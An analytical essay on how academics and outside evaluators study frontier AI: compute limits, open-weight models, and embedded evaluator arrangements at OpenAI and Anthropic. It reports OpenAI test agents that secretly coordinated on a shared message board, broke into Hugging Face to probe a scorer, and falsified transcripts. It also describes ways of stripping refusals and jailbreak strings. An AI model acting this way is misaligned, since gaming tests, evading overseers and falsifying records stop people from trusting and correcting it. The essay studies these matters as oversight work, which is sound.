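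In September 2025 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, had a cluster of 256 A100s, an Nvidia chip from 2020. It accepted new outside users only if they had AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences. Even so, some of the research done on the cluster has reached legislators. One team spent a few hundred dollars on further training Meta's Llama 2, after which the model refused fewer than 1% of harmful requests. The Center says that participants in a series of AI forums in the US Congress mentioned the result.

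### How long would a frontier training run take?

An A100 can do at most 312 trillion operations a second with the 16-bit numbers common in training, by Nvidia's specification. The Center's 256 could together do about 8 × 10^16. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so a rate of 40% of the maximum is respectable. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, which gives:

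256 × 3.12 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 2.8 × 10^21 operations a day

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. Dividing that by the number of operations per day gives about 180,000 days, or roughly 500 years. Epoch labels its estimate "speculative", but even if the true figure were a tenth as large, the run would take 50 years.

Isambard-AI's advertised speed isn't comparable. STFC, the British research council for scientific facilities, gives it as more than 21 × 10^18 operations a second, using 8-bit numbers. Divided among 5,448 chips, that is about 3.9 × 10^15 each, close to Nvidia's maximum for 8-bit work when the chip can also skip half the multiplications. The maximum for ordinary 16-bit training is about a quarter of that, or 9.9 × 10^14. At 40% of the 16-bit maximum, the whole machine does about 1.9 × 10^23 operations a day and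 would need a little over seven years to train Grok 4, whereas using the advertised speed would give an estimate of less than two years.

The same method gives these times for other models, using Epoch's estimates for the companies' models and the calculation below for Apertus:

| Model | Operations to train it | On 256 A100s | On all of Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight, January 2026) | 5.8 × 10^24 | 6 years | 31 days |
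| Apertus (Swiss universities, September 2025) | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6 years | 34 days |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21 years | 113 days |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 65 years | 1 year |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5 × 10^26 (speculative) | 500 years | 7 years |

Britain could in theory train a model the size of GPT-5 if no one else used the machine for a year. No research group will get that much time. The largest project in the 2026 call would have had 1.4 million GPU hours, or about 11 days of the whole machine. That is enough for 2 × 10^24 operations, a third of the compute used to train Kimi K2.5 and 1/250 of that used for Grok 4. The training times also cover only one successful run, and developers make many experimental runs first.

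### The largest university-led run

Apertus is probably the largest language model trained by a university-led team. The paper *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) lists a core team from EPFL and ETH Zurich, Switzerland's two federal technical universities, and advisers who include staff of the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. The larger version has 70 billion weights, according to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*. The training data was 15 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words), according to Swisscom (2025).

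A standard rule of thumb converts these numbers into training compute. For each token, the computer does about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. That makes six in total:

6 × (70 × 10^9 weights) × (15 × 10^12 tokens) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

Grok 4 took about 80 times as many operations to train as Apertus, and GPT-5 took about ten times as many. Even GPT-4, which was two and a half years old when Apertus came out, took more than three times as many. Apertus, the largest model that universities have trained, also falls below the 10^25 operations at which the EU presumes that a model has systemic risk, so the safety rules that academics helped write for the EU don't automatically cover it.

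But the shortage of chips only partly explains why Apertus trails the leading models. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* that Apertus had passed four million downloads but that weaknesses on key tasks limited its competitiveness. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, took slightly less training compute than Apertus by these estimates, yet it scored almost as high as GPT-5 on Epoch's index of capabilities. Moonshot may have had better data, better methods or many more experimental runs, and a university with more chips would still have to match any such advantages.

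Imanol Schlag, co-leader of the Swiss Apertus project, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that it is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Blick's *Apertus 2.0* reports that the next version, due in 2027, is already training on thousands of chips and will be the largest the team's own infrastructure can handle. As CSCS (2026) points out, safety researchers can inspect Apertus's training data and code as well as its weights. If they find that the model behaves badly, they can search the data for the text that caused it.

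### Inspecting a model takes far fewer chips

Researchers who only want to run a model and read its activations mainly need enough memory to hold the weights. The A100s in the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation* have 80 gigabytes (GB) each and come eight to a machine. The number of chips for a model with one trillion weights depends on how precisely the developer or researcher stores each weight:

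| Precision | Memory for the weights | A100s to hold them | In whole machines of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (2 bytes per weight) | 2,000 GB | 25 | 32 |
| 8-bit (1 byte) | 1,000 GB | 13 | 16 |
| 4-bit (half a byte) | 500 GB | 7 | 8 |

The last column leaves some room for the activations, but very long inputs or many users at once would need more memory. Rounding the weights to fewer bits can change a model's behaviour slightly, so for delicate work a researcher may want the format the developer released.

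The cluster of 256 A100s that would need 500 years to train Grok 4 could therefore hold a trillion-weight model at full 16-bit precision on an eighth of its chips. A rich university can hold such a model on its own hardware. Princeton's 300 H100s, with 80 GB each, could hold twelve copies.

The largest open models now have more than a trillion weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Moonshot stores most of them in about four bits each, and Hyperstack, a company that rents out chips, measured the download at 1,560 GB. Holding the model takes 20 A100s, which means using three eight-GPU machines. It wouldn't fit on NDIF's eight H200s, which have about 1,130 GB of memory in total.

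Altering a model can take more memory than reading it. Retraining every weight by the usual method takes around 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the computer also has to store the adjustments and some running averages. A model with a trillion weights would need about 200 A100s to hold all this. But researchers rarely need to retrain every weight, because they can freeze the model and train a small add-on. One of the smallest possible add-ons was enough to cause emergent misalignment in open models.

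Faults in open models can also turn up in closed ones. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues, whose work the Center's cluster supported, used open models' gradients to find odd strings of text that made the models answer harmful requests. Some of the same strings also worked on GPT-4, whose weights were not public. Academics also don't have to worry that the developer will alter or retire an open model during a study, whereas OpenAI is retiring the models of its own that Betley's team fine-tuned.

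### Four months behind, by one measure

The value of open-weight models for safety research depends on how closely they resemble frontier models. Epoch found that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones between January and late May 2026, compared with an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

Epoch measured the lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. For each day, Epoch took the highest-scoring open model available and found the most recent date on which the best model in existence was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the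 recalculations.

That is a generous standard. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Closed developers also don't always release their best models, so the comparison leaves those models out. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it notes that the firms hosting open models for private tests may run them badly, which would exaggerate the difference.

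The lag also depends on which ability is measured. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* estimated that two open models from 2026 were four to seven months behind on hacking tasks, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated a lag of six to seven months for a newer open model, GLM-5.3.

For many academic purposes, a lag of half a year is tolerable. Active Site's laboratory trial took about that long to publish after its last session. An academic who studies today's best open model will therefore often be examining abilities as recent as those in a careful study of a closed model. But models with similar test scores may have different faults. The index measures what models can do, and provides little evidence about whether they deceive people or how well they resist misuse.

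### What a download doesn't include

The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dangerous tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. Anyone who had used GLM-5.2 as a stand-in for Claude would have judged Claude's capability roughly correctly but badly misjudged how it responds to dangerous requests.

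Each developer's training can also produce its own faults. Vetter's team found that open models have persona features similar to GPT-4o's, but that finding can't show that a 2026 OpenAI model has the same features, or rule out a new problem introduced by OpenAI's training.

Researchers also can't learn from open weights about a company's unreleased models or what its staff use them for. OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so studying downloaded models would not have warned an outsider about that test. Most open-weight developers don't publish their training data either, though Apertus is an exception.

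Academics also lack the logs that show how people use and misuse a model. The Apertus team is trying to collect some. Blick reports that since September 2026, people who choose Apertus in Lumo, an AI assistant from the Swiss company Proton, have been able to share anonymised chats with the researchers. Few criminals are likely to agree to this, so the chats should help more with improving the model than with measuring misuse.

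### Does studying open weights spread the hazard?

Open-weight models are available to people who want to cause harm as well as to researchers studying the dangers. AISI points out that developers who release a model's weights permanently lose the ability to monitor misuse, ban attackers or withdraw the model. Refusal training is often easy to undo, and AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking a few more times.

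Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned public fixes for the Firefox web browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes hadn't yet reached users, so attackers could have exploited the flaws.

Defenders of open models reply that potential victims need these models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the attack by OpenAI's agents. Its head, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls this overstated, because a criminal gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. He thinks the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", which leaves room for releasing models that lack them.

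Databricks co-founder Andy Konwinski makes a second reply in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He argues that safety depends on many people being able to find mistakes, and that a few companies now decide who may look. He wants a shared research organisation with frontier-scale computers, funded by public and charitable money, though he concedes that it wouldn't match the largest companies' budgets. Closed models have plenty of faults for outsiders to find. The Next Web reports, for example, that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the models' developers can at least fix these faults.

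Both sides have a point, but the objection is to releasing weights, and academics mostly don't make that decision. Moonshot and Z.ai have already released theirs, and a professor who examines a copy adds very little to the danger. But academics who call for more releases have an interest of their own, because they work with open weights, much as the biologists at Asilomar wanted their experiments to resume. Researchers' convenience is a poor reason to accept the irreversible release of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

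NDIF's design suggests a compromise, since it works much like the server-side tools that Casper's team proposed for closed models. Its users never get a copy of the weights, and the host can cut off anyone who misuses the service. So far it is set up to host open models, which its users could download and run themselves if they had enough chips.

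## Outside evaluators inside the companies

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and only OpenAI had the records of what they did and why. Outsiders had to go to OpenAI's offices to read those records.

### Six days at OpenAI

Three outside evaluators visited OpenAI for a total of six days. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for the nonprofit evaluator METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, of the safety research group Redwood Research, joined them on contract. Their first visit began on 29 July and lasted two days, and OpenAI invited them back twice in August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's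 models, worth about $400,000. That is about 400 times the largest credit an academic can get from OpenAI's Researcher Access Program.

The team worked through about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

The team had planned to leave after two days, but its return visits greatly improved the evidence and let it estimate how much it was missing. At first it had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in, so agents that stayed out of it were probably underrepresented. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by whether the agent had used the main message board. The team traced 100 randomly chosen messages to their senders and concluded that the agents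 in its transcripts produced well over 95% of the board's activity.

OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, each on its own hacking task. Mistakes in the test made some tasks impossible, and agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for one another in a system they all used to install software. About 1,200 agents ended up on this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments.

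The investigation also changed the account of the agents' motive. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that OpenAI first said the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that they broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents could already produce the right answers, but they believed the scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never set up such a check. A rule based on the first account might have called for developers to guard their answer keys better, without addressing the agents' main reason for the attack.

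### What the investigators couldn't establish

The three investigators had six days and 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. These assistants wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One overlooked a large amount of data for an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators caught those errors but expect they missed others. They noticed no deliberate lies, but aren't confident they would have noticed any.

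That is a serious weakness, which the report acknowledges. The broad findings probably still hold, since counting the agents on the board doesn't require an AI to judge their character. The descriptions of what agents were thinking are less reliable. In one case the assistant failed to make clear that an agent had done something plainly malicious and deceptive.

The terms also limited the August investigation by excluding how the behaviour arose in training, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The team couldn't question the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. In July, METR had proposed that companies log incidents like this one and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the investigation. The Decoder reports that one of the central questions in such investigations was to be how training and deployment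 had produced an agent's motives, a question the August investigation left out.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. It cut some details of how the research model was trained and allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private version. In return, the investigators could say at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without acknowledgement, and they said it hadn't. These terms were better than those of two months earlier, when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before release and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary.

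In a footnote to the August report, Wijk and colleagues write that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but this is the pressure Lawrence Chan described when he said testers must stay on a company's good side.

### Anthropic's resident evaluators

Outside testing used to be much less formal. METR said early on, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that companies had given it some non-public access and free computing, but that it had no formal arrangement with any of them.

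On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced a formal arrangement for outside evaluators to work inside the company. Reuters reported that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

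The six can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture (how the networks are built). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* attributes the last restriction to Anthropic's fear of leaks, since evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the six are doing.

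Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly disagree with a redaction without revealing the hidden text. These terms are a real improvement on the August terms at OpenAI. Anthropic may have been reluctant to agree to them. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

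METR's terms don't apply to everyone Anthropic calls an outside evaluator. The company is setting up three tiers:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in this tier.
- The second tier gives evaluators more information and lets them publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge publicly.
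- The third adds access like an employee's. Only METR has it so far.

Readers of an independent review of Anthropic therefore need to know which tier it came from. A favourable review from the first tier is weaker evidence, because the public might never have seen an unfavourable one.

Anthropic compares the scheme to banking, where regulators place examiners inside large banks, and concedes that the parallel isn't perfect. The biggest difference is that bank examiners work for the regulator, and the bank doesn't choose them and can't end the arrangement. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out that large banks get whole teams of examiners. He thinks six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. The August investigation supports his view,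 since three people needed a lot of machine help to understand one incident.

METR has at least shown that it will criticise Anthropic in public. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR concluded that this section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report didn't adequately support its own conclusion. The section covered the risks of AI systems doing AI research and relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, its framing, and how finely its questions distinguished between answers. A social scientist with the questionnaire could make the same objections. METR wrote that review before Anthropic gave it desks and laptops, so the review doesn't establish how METR will behave now. METR has since published reviews of two sections of the August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November.

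### OpenAI's four agreements

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators on 12 September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same day to match him. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, the day California sued it over the Hugging Face attack. In a statement quoted by ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says the evaluators will get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

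Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI has turned this into four claims for Apollo to check:

1. Training didn't reward subversion.
2. Strong tests don't bring it out.
3. Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

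According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo will see training records, including rewards and any available reasoning, and can query checkpoints itself. OpenAI may withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not because it makes the company look bad.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo describing an unusual rule: it can't publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned over lunch that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or a log that proved it before publishing the claim. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. The rule protects the company from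 gossip, but it also gives the company a say over the sort of evidence that insiders are best placed to provide.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding success. METR sets its own priorities within agreed limits. METR and OpenAI have also tentatively agreed that METR will test OpenAI's monitoring system again. In an earlier exercise, METR and Redwood each lent one person for three weeks and found several new vulnerabilities in that system.

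The main terms compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | About the same as internal risk teams, apart from customer data, privileged material and model architecture | No company veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly resist their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Agreed models and periods; employees approved by OpenAI | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
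| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Approved models, safety documents and researchers | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | "Deep access" to models and systems, not defined further | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

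### Whether OpenAI kept the promise

Altman had promised "employee-like access", and many safety researchers said the November terms fell well short of it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx argues that employees tell an evaluator what to look for, so an evaluator who meets only approved employees may never hear about the problem.

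Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. OpenAI had fired him and two other safety employees. He may hold a grievance as a result, but few people know better what the August investigators could and couldn't see.

Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, found a footnote in which OpenAI admits that METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR proposed in October. METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have.

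OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that there is a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking safety claims.

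The critics are right that the published terms fall short of the promise of employee-like access, because evaluators can talk only to approved staff about agreed subjects. But the access can also be compared with what outside evaluators have had before. Charnock's team knew of none who had ever had full access to the activations and gradients of a closed model. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), is to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models while they train, and may come close to that level of access.

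Goodfire's independence from OpenAI is questionable. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, since OpenAI's researchers are the main audience. He also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He is still glad that OpenAI voluntarily brought in credible partners.

### Governments also need an invitation

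The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have advantages that nonprofits and most university departments lack. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits governments with deep expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and predicting how attackers might behave.

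This expertise helped CAISI find two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). CAISI first thought the product's other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker. It later got past those defences by combining the flaws with a trick on the AI itself, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. A tester who knew only AI or only conventional security might have stopped too early.

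Yet the agreements with both institutes are voluntary, as OpenAI says on the same page. AISI is a government body, but it tests a model before release because the developer allows it to. The developer also influences how long AISI has, as with its short test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer that skipped AISI would lose some goodwill and useful advice, but under such an agreement it would break no law. In this respect, AISI's position before a release is closer to a professor's than to that of the European Commission, which has been able to demand access to a model since August 2026.

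Public status does help afterwards, because AISI can publish what goes wrong in its own tests without worrying about sales. Wijk and colleagues link to an AISI incident report when they note that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. If they are right, the behaviour they studied isn't peculiar to OpenAI. They couldn't have established that from OpenAI's records.

### From invitations to audits

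All the American arrangements so far depend on promises. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and agreed to independent assessment of their safety controls. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company can decide for itself that a narrow assessment is enough.

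A January 2026 proposal defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification with deep and secure access to non-public information. The auditor checks whether the developer's claims about safety and security are true, then judges its systems and practices against relevant standards. According to the proposal, publishing more documents can't replace this because some details are legitimately confidential and others take an expert to interpret.

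The proposal grades audits by four AI Assurance Levels. AAL-1, the lowest, is a time-limited audit of a system. AAL-4, the highest, requires continuous verification that would hold up even if somebody tried to deceive the auditor. The scale is useful because "independent assessment" can mean very different things, and readers can use the level to judge how much confidence an audit deserves.

The August investigation would rank near the bottom of that scale. It lasted six days, and the team couldn't collect data directly from OpenAI's systems, so they relied on what staff gave them and on OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted. Most transcripts also seemed to be missing a little of what the agent had done. The team did trace messages to estimate how much of the board's activity they had, which is the kind of check an auditor should make. METR's place inside Anthropic allows something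 closer to continuous checking, but it can't rule out deception as long as one company can decide what counts as model architecture.

A state could make audits compulsory by law, and California nearly did. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year. The later SB 53 requires disclosure instead, which is less than signatories of the EU's Code commit to.

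A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States. The commenter wrote that if companies won't volunteer this, legislation should impose it once an incident is severe enough. This seems the right model for accidents, because an airline doesn't choose who investigates its crashes, and the investigators don't have to worry that a blunt report will keep them from being invited back.

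Compulsory audits would also raise the problem of who pays. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models. METR can afford this because it has donors, and it raised commitments of around $71 million over six months in 2026. Donations may not cover yearly audits of every large developer, and auditors who charge the companies would have a reason to please them.

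### Why none of them is a university

None of the named embedded assessors is a university. METR and SecureBio are nonprofits, Faculty (which is negotiating a role at Anthropic) belongs to Accenture, and the others at OpenAI are specialist research organisations. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said why no universities are included, but the work suggests several reasons.

Evaluation inside companies moves quickly. The METR team arrived at OpenAI 16 days after the period it was investigating and published ten days after its last visit. A university would probably not have finished negotiating the contract in that time. Academics also have students to teach, which makes it hard to match Apollo's commitment of six people to a single company for four months. A doctoral student on such a team might have nothing to put in a thesis if the best results were confidential.

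Secrecy is harder still. METR's Anthropic team has to keep its work secret from the rest of METR, whereas students and visitors in a university laboratory expect to discuss what everyone is working on. Holding such secrets also attracts thieves. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys and later probed its systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive. A computer science department would need much stricter security than it normally has.

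Publication rules may be the easiest obstacle to remove. Many universities refuse research contracts that let a sponsor block publication, so they couldn't have accepted the terms of METR's June evaluation or of Anthropic's first tier. They could more easily accept narrow redactions that researchers can dispute in public. Evaluators who negotiate such terms make it easier for universities to work inside the companies too.

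Individual academics could also take part as contractors. Greenblatt joined the August investigation as a contractor to METR while working for another organisation, and a professor on leave could do the same. The professor would bring the methods of their discipline and follow the same confidentiality rules as the rest of the team. Universities can also do some evaluations without an invitation. METR tested several DeepSeek and Qwen models without the companies' involvement, which was possible because the weights were public.

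### Rules from other people's investigations

An academic who never enters OpenAI can still use the August report to draft several rules for testing AI agents. Developers should check that test tasks are possible before giving them to agents. They should assume that agents may communicate through any tool they share. They should also store records where agents can't alter them, because Wijk and colleagues found small, deliberate falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts, though these looked like experiments and were easy to spot.

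Anyone writing a training rule to forbid whatever made the research model so persistent would need to know how OpenAI trained it, and that information is redacted. Academics can only work with the questions that the evaluators had permission to answer.

They also can't check the analysis. In most sciences, a sceptic can ask for the data and run the numbers again, as Schreiber and Goldstein did with the emergent misalignment experiments by training their own models. Here, the 1,300 transcripts belong to OpenAI, and nobody can repeat the incident because OpenAI has locked the model away. OpenAI wrote its own report on the attack, but it drew partly on the investigators' findings, and the investigators neither saw it before publication nor verified it. Agreement between the two accounts is therefore weaker evidence than a replication. A rule-writer should treat the investigators' report as one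 careful account, and might reasonably ask for a second team to examine the same files before basing anything expensive on it.

Academics may be better placed than evaluators to write the rules for evaluation. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. These demands are sensible, but METR was negotiating its own access at the time. A law professor with no access to protect could ask for more, such as a regulator that picks the evaluators, or a ban on company lawyers approving the text. Nearly all the evidence needed to argue for these measures is already public, including the investigators' admission that they thought about future invitations while drafting.

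The findings from OpenAI's new arrangements will take longer. Apollo hasn't given a start date, and even if its team had started the day OpenAI signed, the four months would not end until mid-March 2027. Anyone who drafts a rule on embedded evaluation before then will be able to criticise the contracts but will have little evidence of what evaluators can find under them.
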